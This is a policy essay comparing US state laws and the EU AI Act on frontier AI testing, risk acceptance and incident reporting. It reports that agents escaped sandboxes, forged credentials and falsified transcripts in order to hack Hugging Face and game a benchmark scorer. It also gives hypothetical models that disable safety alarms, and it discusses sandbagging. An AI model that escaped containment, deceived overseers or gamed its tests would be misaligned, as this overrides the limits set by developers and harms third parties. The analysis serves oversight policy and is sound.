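NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that testing the model itself is harder than checking records. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that test results may not reveal much about how a model behaves outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said results vary more when evaluators test a system of several agents instead of a single model. NPR also describes the relationship between outside evaluators and the companies they assess as lopsided, and reports that the evaluators may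 have conflicts of interest.

In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a voluntary pledge at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A developer could make the pledge enforceable under SB 53 by writing it into its framework, but the law does not require this. Two California measures from the same month address the supply of outside checkers. SB 813 covers independent verification bodies, and AB 1405 covers AI auditors.

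Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, defend SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law. They argue that governments risk locking in bad rules if they regulate too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They say SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws, while public bodies check the companies' claims. One contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

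Checking is less developed than Ziosi and colleagues' description suggests. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries but no power to inspect a developer's tests. The Attorney General can demand documents through an investigative subpoena, as Bonta did after the Hugging Face intrusion. When he sued, his office complained that OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times. Ziosi and colleagues themselves recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, and they treat the level of detail in frameworks as something the state still has to decide. New York may be able to decide this more easily because, as Gluck reports, the amended RAISE Act lets regulators write binding rules on how the law works.

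The amount of checking needed may also grow quickly. Mondaq counts a handful of models above the 10^26 threshold today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A few nonprofits can read a handful of system cards closely enough to notice a missing tier, but they would struggle to do the same for 200 models.

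## The European duty to assess and reduce systemic risk

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require a large developer to describe how it reduces catastrophic risk and to follow that description, but they let the developer decide how much to reduce the risk. Under Article 55, a provider could describe its safeguards honestly, apply them as described and still break the law by leaving too much risk in place.

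### What Article 55 requires

The duty covers risks that may come from developing, releasing or using a model, and the sources of those risks, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Providers must also evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

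Pell could comply with SB 53 by promising only 20 tests, but that promise would not by itself establish compliance in Europe. The European Commission could argue that 20 tests fall short of the state of the art, or that Pell saw a model switch off a safety alarm and released the model without doing anything about the problem.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The harm must be able to spread widely, but the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

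This definition might cover the hospital model that kept prescribing overdoses, even though SB 53's might not. The provider could reply that a much weaker model might also get doses wrong, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. But hospitals would presumably let a model prescribe unchecked only if it seemed very capable.

Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough. Most of the detail comes from a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025.

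### From a list of risks to a decision

Independent experts wrote the code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the duties in Article 55. Marta Ziosi, one of the vice-chairs, later defended SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law.

A provider that signs must first write a Safety and Security Framework. Unlike in a Californian framework, the provider must explain and justify how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also list the safeguards it would need at each level of risk and estimate when its models will reach the next level. The provider must finalize the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can change its criteria later, even after seeing test results, but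 must record what it changed and why.

The assessment starts with a list of risks. The provider compiles part of the list itself, using broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights. Four risks must always appear on it:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

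The chapter defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This avoids the difficulty with SB 53's word "evade" because the definition does not require the model to resist control. For example, an unplugged cable that blocks a shutdown order can cause a loss of control.

For each risk, the provider develops scenarios of how the harm might happen, gathers evidence from sources such as incident databases, and tests the model. The tests must be rigorous enough for other researchers to reproduce. The testers need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, and enough time to test it. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it could. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one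 already judged safe, or the provider has searched early and found nobody qualified.

The provider then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. An estimate can be as rough as "moderate" or "critical", so two companies could describe the same risk differently.

Next, the provider compares the result with its acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached. The provider must add a safety margin because tests may miss things and safeguards may fail. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

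A company must normally send the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release. The report must justify the company's decision to release the model and identify conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, which makes it harder for the company to show only its best results.

The chapter also requires companies to assign responsibility for these decisions to particular people. One way to comply is to appoint a senior executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development. This wouldn't prevent what Crawford calls "accountability laundering" between companies, but it would make it harder for managers inside one company to blame each other.

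Much of this information may never become public. Signatories must publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, whereas SB 53 requires publication. This difference may matter to the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers. OpenAI signed the Code, and the four dangers in its Frontier Governance Framework match the Code's four compulsory risks. OpenAI could have reported a tier for loss of control to EU regulators without publishing it under SB 53, and the Midas Project would have had no way of knowing.

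### Misalignment as a source of risk

To analyze a risk, the provider has to examine where it comes from. Samwald and colleagues divide the possible sources into what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the circumstances in which people use it. They call the tendencies "propensities" and include "misalignment with human intent", "misalignment with human values", unreliable performance, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, and "colluding" with other AI models.

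A model's propensity to do something can differ from its capability to do it. A model might be able to disable an alarm but never do it, or it might repeatedly try and fail because it cannot find the right setting. A company that tested only whether its model could disable the alarm would not learn how often the model does so when someone asks it to keep output high.

Another listed propensity is "lawlessness", which includes disregard for "legal duties that would be imposed on similarly situated persons". SB 53 also compares a model's conduct with a human's, but its comparison covers only conduct that would amount to one of a few serious crimes. The European version covers a tendency to ignore any legal duty, including a doctor's duty to stop a harmful prescription.

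The chapter defines deception as behavior that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. Under that definition, emails that regularly convinced people of a false claim could count as deception regardless of what had produced them, so nobody would have to find the line "no donor exists" in the logs of the charity's fundraising model.

Critics could object to much of this vocabulary, including the definition of an insider threat, which lists AI models alongside disgruntled employees and corporate spies. But the provider must address that threat by running the model in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) and checking its training data for tampering. The provider may also have to filter out training data that could give the model undesirable propensities. These requirements treat misalignment as a result of how the company made its product, which is close to Gravestein's position,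 although he rejects the word "misalignment."

Outside experts wrote the list, so it does not by itself show what European legislators believed. Legislators did refer to problems of control related to alignment with human intent in recital 110 of the Act's preamble. The binding text of Article 55 is more general, and a provider that did not sign the Code could dispute whether a particular propensity is among the "sources" it must assess, though it would be hard to argue that loss of control has nothing to do with misalignment.

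### One test result

To see how a propensity affects a release, suppose Harlow, Pell's more careful competitor, has signed the Code and wants to release its model in Europe. In three of Harlow's 400 simulated tasks, the model switched off a safety alarm that kept interrupting its work.

Harlow's list already includes loss of control, and the test result identifies misalignment with human intent as a source of it. Harlow writes a scenario in which the model runs 60 battery plants and turns off alarms at several of them during a heat wave. The operators would lose the signal to intervene.

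Harlow's framework has a tier for models that can run a plant for a whole day without help, and this model has reached it. At that tier, the framework allows a release only if Harlow can be 95 percent confident that the model interferes with alarms in fewer than 1 task in 1,000. The model did so in 3 of 400 tasks, a rate of 7.5 in 1,000, so Harlow cannot release it.

As before, Harlow retrains the model, blocks the command for switching off alarms and runs 2,000 more tasks without a failure. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tasks would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. The 2,000 tasks therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 2,000, which is still over Harlow's limit. Harlow needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure, so it runs 1,000 more.

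These tests all check whether the model switches the alarm off. The Code also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behavior, so an outside evaluator might leave the model in charge of a simulated plant for a week. Suppose the evaluator finds that the model sometimes raises the alarm's trigger temperature. The alarm still works but sounds too late, which is how the fire started in the earlier example. Harlow has to treat this as interference and repeat the assessment.

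This time Harlow changes the product so that a person must approve every change to an alarm, and finds the remaining risk acceptable. In its Model Report, Harlow gives the test results and states that its decision depends on human approval. If Harlow later learns that a customer is letting the model change alarms by itself, it has to reconsider its justification and update the report.

The evaluator might also have missed the problem. In that case, a fire would not prove that Harlow had broken Article 55, because the Act does not require providers to eliminate risk. The Commission would have to examine the quality of the tests and safeguards, much as an American court would when judging reasonable care, but it could ask for them before any fire happened.

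Harlow chose to put the alarm rate in its criteria. The Code requires tiers to refer to capabilities, but including propensities is optional, so another company could define its tiers entirely by how long a model can work without help. One advantage is that good behavior in tests could not keep a highly capable model in a low tier, but three disabled alarms would not move the model into a higher tier either. The company would still have to consider the alarms when deciding whether the risk was acceptable, though it would have more freedom to explain them away.

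### Signing the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission says signing reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty.

The safety chapter of the code of practice states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A company that meets a European harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request, gets more protection because the law presumes that it complies with the duties the standard covers.

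In September 2026, the European Commission listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it had to show in other ways that it met the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta was not on the list.

Article 55 still applies to Meta if it provides a model with systemic risk. *Article 55* requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. For example, Meta could use its own categories of risk and explain why they cover the same risks as the Code's. It would still have a duty to mitigate even though it never promised to follow the Code.

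The Commission will probably compare such an alternative with the Code anyway, because the Code is the most detailed account of what it considers adequate. A provider that had never tested for loss of control would therefore need a good explanation, whether or not it had signed. CSET expects that the safety chapter may also influence what people demand of frontier developers outside Europe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

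The AI Office could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

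The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and thinks the requests show that the AI Office now expects companies to be ready.

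Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The Commission did not name its recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

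The requests' title, "Simple request for information", caused some confusion about whether companies had to answer. A company may decline a "simple request" under new rules for AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. Requests to model providers instead rest on Article 91, and Mondaq calls them legally binding. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, links the requests to incidents in which models left their test environments. It mentions OpenAI models that used websites and communication channels despite internal rules against doing so. This may explain the questions about safety, but it cannot explain why more than 30 companies had to account for their training data. The Commission might have sent some requests soon after gaining its powers even without the incidents.

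The Commission took a harder tone in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said that the Commission could require providers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall their models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. By demanding that the companies get their models under control, Regnier both described the models as out of control and held the companies responsible.

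People outside the Commission have only limited ways to start a case about Article 55. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool does not accept complaints about model providers' duties. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain about the provider through a separate channel. In the port example, Company B could complain about Company A, but the port operator could not use either channel, even though it suffered the damage.

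Insiders have a third channel, which is anonymous and open to contractors. SB 53's strongest protections cover only employees responsible for assessing safety risks. Pell's engineer could use the European channel, and so could a sales colleague who found the same test records.

### What the Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus did not change the text of Article 55 or the Commission's powers to investigate and fine model providers. Its best-known changes delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run power grids. Rules for many of these systems now start on December 2, 2027, and for others on August 2, 2028.

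The delay reverses the order that Newsom and Ng would have preferred. Both wanted rules that depend on how people use a model, but in Europe the duties on the model's provider are already enforceable while much of the law on risky uses is not. Harlow already has to assess its model for loss of control under Article 55, but the special rules for an AI system that controls a battery plant may not apply until late 2027.

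The Omnibus rewrote the provision on assessing codes of practice. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the duties in Article 55, taking the AI Board's opinion into account, and publish its conclusion. It can no longer formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, which was one possible way of extending the Code to companies that refused to sign.

The AI Office is also now solely responsible for most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. For those systems, it can inspect offices, examine records and order a company to preserve data. A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model will therefore often deal with one regulator for both. National authorities still oversee some systems, including certain ones used in critical infrastructure, so Harlow might have to deal with the AI Office about its model and a national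 regulator about its battery software.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Providers set their own acceptance criteria under the Code, which seems to give them the same freedom as an American framework does. Pell could set a criterion that its model is acceptable if the model interferes with alarms in fewer than 10 percent of tasks. The model did so in 1 of 20 tests, or 5 percent, so Pell might claim that it had passed.

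The safety margin is the first obstacle to this plan. One failure in 20 tests is consistent with a true failure rate above 20 percent, and Pell would have to allow for that uncertainty. Pell might then raise its limit to 1 task in 3. The Code would require it to justify that limit to the AI Office, and it is hard to imagine a convincing argument for letting a model disable a third of the safety alarms it encounters.

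The Commission can also reject a provider's criteria as too lax and demand further safeguards, because Article 55 requires the provider to mitigate systemic risk, not merely to meet its own criteria. California's Attorney General has no equivalent power under SB 53.

How useful this power is depends partly on timing. The AI Office may receive the Model Report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the provider has first sent a shorter version and the Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but providers do not need its permission to release them. An order issued after release could still stop most of the danger from a model that runs on the provider's servers, but it would not affect downloaded copies of an open model.

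The Commission would also have to explain why the provider's limit was wrong, because neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum failure rate. The company could take the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. Pell's limit of 1 in 3 would be easy to challenge. Harlow's limit of 1 in 1,000 might be too high for a model that performs 100,000 tasks a year, but the Commission would need evidence about how often a disabled alarm leads to a fire, and Harlow would have most of that evidence.

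The Commission has begun to rely less on what providers tell it. According to etailment, it is building secure test environments in which to examine the most advanced models itself, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process. If the Office cannot afford enough staff and computing power to repeat a provider's tests, it will often have to rely on the provider's own account of why the risk is acceptable.

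## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face intrusion

A regulator that depends on a company's own account of its models can learn a lot from failures if the company has to report them. SB 1047, SB 53, both versions of the RAISE Act and Article 55 of the EU AI Act all include a reporting duty. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and California's emergency office said the event fell below the state's reporting threshold.

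### What developers must report

SB 1047 would have required a developer to report some incidents in which nobody was hurt. According to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm in one of four ways: a model autonomously did something no user requested, its weights were stolen or escaped, important controls failed, or somebody used the model without authorization to cause critical harm. The original RAISE Act had a similar list, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and required the incident to provide evidence of an increased risk.

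SB 53 has a narrower category, the "critical safety incident". The text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
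- A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. The amended RAISE Act has the same four categories, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also uses this definition, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI.

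California's legislature had considered a broader version of SB 53. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including one that limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

The EU AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Its definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This definition also depends on harm, but one serious injury can be enough. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice gives companies that sign it two days to make a first report about disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen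 for most other serious harm.

| Law | Incidents that injure nobody | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Covered if they increase the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Attorney General |
| Original RAISE Act | Covered if they give evidence of increased risk | 72 hours | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division |
| SB 53 | Mostly excluded, apart from deception of the developer | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
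| Amended RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Covered if they cause another listed harm | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office |

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York's 72-hour deadline can start running earlier, when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company with strong evidence but an unfinished investigation would therefore have more room to delay reporting in California.

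In both states, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. This rule applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose a model seizes the controls of a chemical plant and pressure starts to build in a tank. Until somebody is hurt, the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone, unless the model also deceived the developer. Other laws might still require a warning.

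A California report can be very short. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The California Office of Emergency Services web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal that also takes reports from the public, but the office only has to review those from developers.

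The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027, it must also publish an anonymized annual summary. New York's first summary is due a year later and goes to the governor and legislative leaders.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI said in its August 26 technical report that it had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to stay in its own sandbox without internet access.

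The intrusion involved two models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents and did not intend to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which has more safeguards in the version OpenAI sells to customers.

The problems began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and the unauthorized access. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised them that they did not need to stop it.

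The service crashed on July 4, and the next day OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the cybersecurity tests on July 7. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders in charge of incident response had not yet understood the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

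On July 8, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with Redwood Research at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

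KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible. It told Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly the next day. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

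Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Early accounts had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they looked for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

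The investigators had good evidence about the agents but much less about the company. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and 13. Their remit also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The most detailed evidence about the decisions in May and June is OpenAI's own report.

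OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI's technical report also uses the word "misalignment", but it includes the staff's decision to let a run continue after an alert, which critics of that vocabulary could say the quoted phrase leaves out.

### Did SB 53 require a report?

SB 53 was in force in July, but the amended RAISE Act was not. The categories for model weights and loss of control did not apply because nobody died or was injured. No public account puts the damage anywhere near a billion dollars, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. That leaves the deception category, which has several elements.

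**Deceptive techniques.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation found that the agents had put a lot of effort into finding ways to falsify records of their actions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, an agent made the record show a false result for a command. Such a record is deceptive in the ordinary sense, whatever one thinks about the model's intentions. All the examples the investigators saw were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

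**Against the developer.** In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning about altering transcripts concerned the scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", although the most severe cases included a malicious code change with a misleading description. OpenAI could argue that the agents meant to fool a grading program, not the company. The state could reply that the program was grading the models for OpenAI. An employee who tampers with a time clock deceives the employer, even if no human looks at the clock. A false transcript could also mislead any OpenAI researcher who relied on it.

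The requirement that the deception be used to subvert controls or monitoring is harder to meet with the transcripts, because a scorer measures whether a model succeeds and does not keep it in its sandbox. The agents' use of forged credentials to gain administrator access to OpenAI's internal service fits better, because they used deception to get past a control. But many computer intrusions work by making a system accept something false. If that were always enough, the category would cover a large share of the ways a model can hack its developer, and OpenAI could argue that the legislature would have mentioned hacking if it had meant to include it.

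**The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** This exclusion is narrower than KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them, and it would make little sense to notify the state every time one does. ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on test software, not deception of OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met. Some of the earlier misconduct took place during training, which was not an evaluation.

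Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the most difficult element. They argue that an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries is far less severe than the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. They also argue that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions.

The August reports weaken that argument. OpenAI called the intrusion the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" and warned that it represented "a critical shift in the security landscape". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". It would be awkward for OpenAI to tell the state that the intrusion revealed no material increase in risk after telling the public that it changed what every company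 must prepare for.

OpenAI still has a counterargument because the statute requires the model to use deception "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk. The most alarming parts of the incident, the coordination between hundreds of agents and the break-in at another company, depended little on false transcripts. The forged credentials are better evidence because they gave agents control of a system that was supposed to help contain them.

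Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had concluded in July that the answer was "far from clear". Snow is right about the categories that require injury or catastrophic harm. Arnold and Llerena's caution seems more justified on deception, particularly since Snow spoke 16 days before the reports describing the falsified transcripts. If a company later relied on his statement, a court could give it some weight but would still have to interpret the statute for itself.

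### The same facts under the other laws

The two abandoned definitions fit the intrusion more easily. OpenAI's researchers, who were the users, had asked the agents to attack software inside a test. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was autonomous behavior outside the user's request. A company might argue that "solve this exercise" was a request to do whatever would solve it, but that reading would exclude almost any misconduct by a model working on a task from the category. The incident also involved a serious failure of technical controls, which both laws listed separately.

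SB 1047 required the incident to increase the risk of critical harm, while the original RAISE Act required only that it give evidence of an increased risk. Under SB 1047, OpenAI could have argued that the attack was over by July 20 and that discovering it had made everyone safer. The state would have answered that the risk increased while hundreds of agents were sharing stolen credentials. The original RAISE Act avoided much of this dispute because an attack can be evidence of an increased risk even after it is over.

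The incident would probably have been reportable under either law, although a developer could have disputed whether it pointed to harm on the scale the law required. The 72-hour deadline, counted from July 20, would have fallen on July 23. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion publicly on July 21, so in this case the public would not have learned of it any sooner under a faster deadline.

The definitions in Illinois's law and the amended RAISE Act raise the same difficulties as SB 53's. New York's regulator may be able to reduce the uncertainty because, according to DWT, it has broad power to write rules, which California's emergency office lacks. For example, it could clarify whether forged credentials count as a deceptive technique. It probably could not remove the injury requirement from the other categories, because the legislature wrote that into the statute.

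In Europe, the AI Act's general definition of a serious incident might not cover the intrusion unless the stolen data or the damage to Hugging Face's systems counted as one of the listed harms. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, is more specific about cybersecurity. If the intrusion qualified as a serious breach under the code, OpenAI had until about July 25, five days after learning of its models' involvement, to make a first report to the AI Office.

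The duty is clearest for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had already put it on the market. According to Greenblatt, that model produced roughly 5 percent of the activity. The research model produced most of the rest, but the Act is less clear about models that a company never releases. The AI Office also could not yet fine anyone in July.

### The response in Sacramento

Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, initially defended SB 53. In July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong, and that he had worked with the governor to produce a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". He added that the work was not finished because AI was changing quickly.

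Wiener's emphasis had changed by September. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports Wiener's view that Newsom should have gone with the original draft, SB 1047. Wiener could think SB 53 was worth having and still prefer the stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed. The facts support his preference on incident reporting, because SB 1047's definition would probably have covered the event that state officials said SB 53 did not cover.

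Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called on August 3 for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI published its own proposal on August 21, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53, though it had opposed Wiener's earlier bill.

OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for "potential serious incidents" during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's definition of these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal controls.

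The proposal would fix part of the problem. Its definition does not depend on injury, and the attack on Hugging Face would meet it. The quoted text requires monitoring, which helps because a company cannot report what it has not noticed, but it does not explicitly require a report to the state. It also focuses on confidential information, so it might not cover the earlier example of a model that breaks into a port's systems and wrecks its cranes without exposing any data.

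The Next Web describes the request as an attempt to extend SB 53 to models still in training. The reporting duty already covers those models, so an amendment that mentioned training but still required injury or catastrophic damage would not have brought the Hugging Face intrusion into the main reporting categories.

Reactions to the proposal were mixed. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed it because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release, and he thought hearing this from OpenAI helped. But he called the company's account of its earlier support for SB 53 "a little funny". Pranav Dixit, a journalist at Business Insider, suggested that OpenAI benefited from advertising how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then taking credit for slowing them down. Newport and other critics have a similar suspicion about talk of rogue AI, though in this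 case OpenAI was asking for duties on developers.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI could get the changes passed in time. Neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's spokesperson responded to Politico's questions. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models during training if the legislature failed to act.

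### Waiting for an injury

If developers only have to report after an injury, the law doesn't require them to warn the state beforehand, when a warning would be most useful. On July 5, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. If a law had treated that discovery as a reportable failure of controls, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by July 8, three days before the serious attack on Hugging Face began. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as July 20, a week after the attack ended.

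An earlier report might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI had the same information and still resumed its tests on July 7, and an emergency office with a one-paragraph statement would have understood less than OpenAI did. The report might have helped indirectly if a senior person had needed to approve it and asked why agents were messaging one another. It would at least have given the state a reason to ask questions before another company's systems were involved.

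There are good reasons to limit what companies must report. Agents often try things nobody requested, and most of these attempts fail. On May 8, one of OpenAI's agents could not open files its task depended on, so it tried to reach the internet and failed. If every attempt like this required a report within 72 hours, a small state office would receive far more reports than it could read, and the serious ones would be easier to miss. Injury is also a much clearer test than "increased risk", because companies usually know whether somebody has been hurt but can argue for months about what an incident demonstrates.

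Arnold and Llerena would deal with this by requiring brief reports for a wide range of events, including loss of control and theft of a model even when nobody is harmed, and saving the more demanding duties for a narrower group. Companies could report less urgent incidents periodically, and could send a simple notice during an emergency and the details afterward. This seems reasonable for SB 53. A report that consists of a date and a few short statements takes little effort to write, so it is odd to require it only after a disaster.

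A duty to report what a company discovers can also discourage careful monitoring, much as the foreseeability test can discourage careful testing. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that companies have a reason to skip or weaken risk assessments if reporting depends on them and the law sets no minimum. This risk is the best argument for OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring compulsory.

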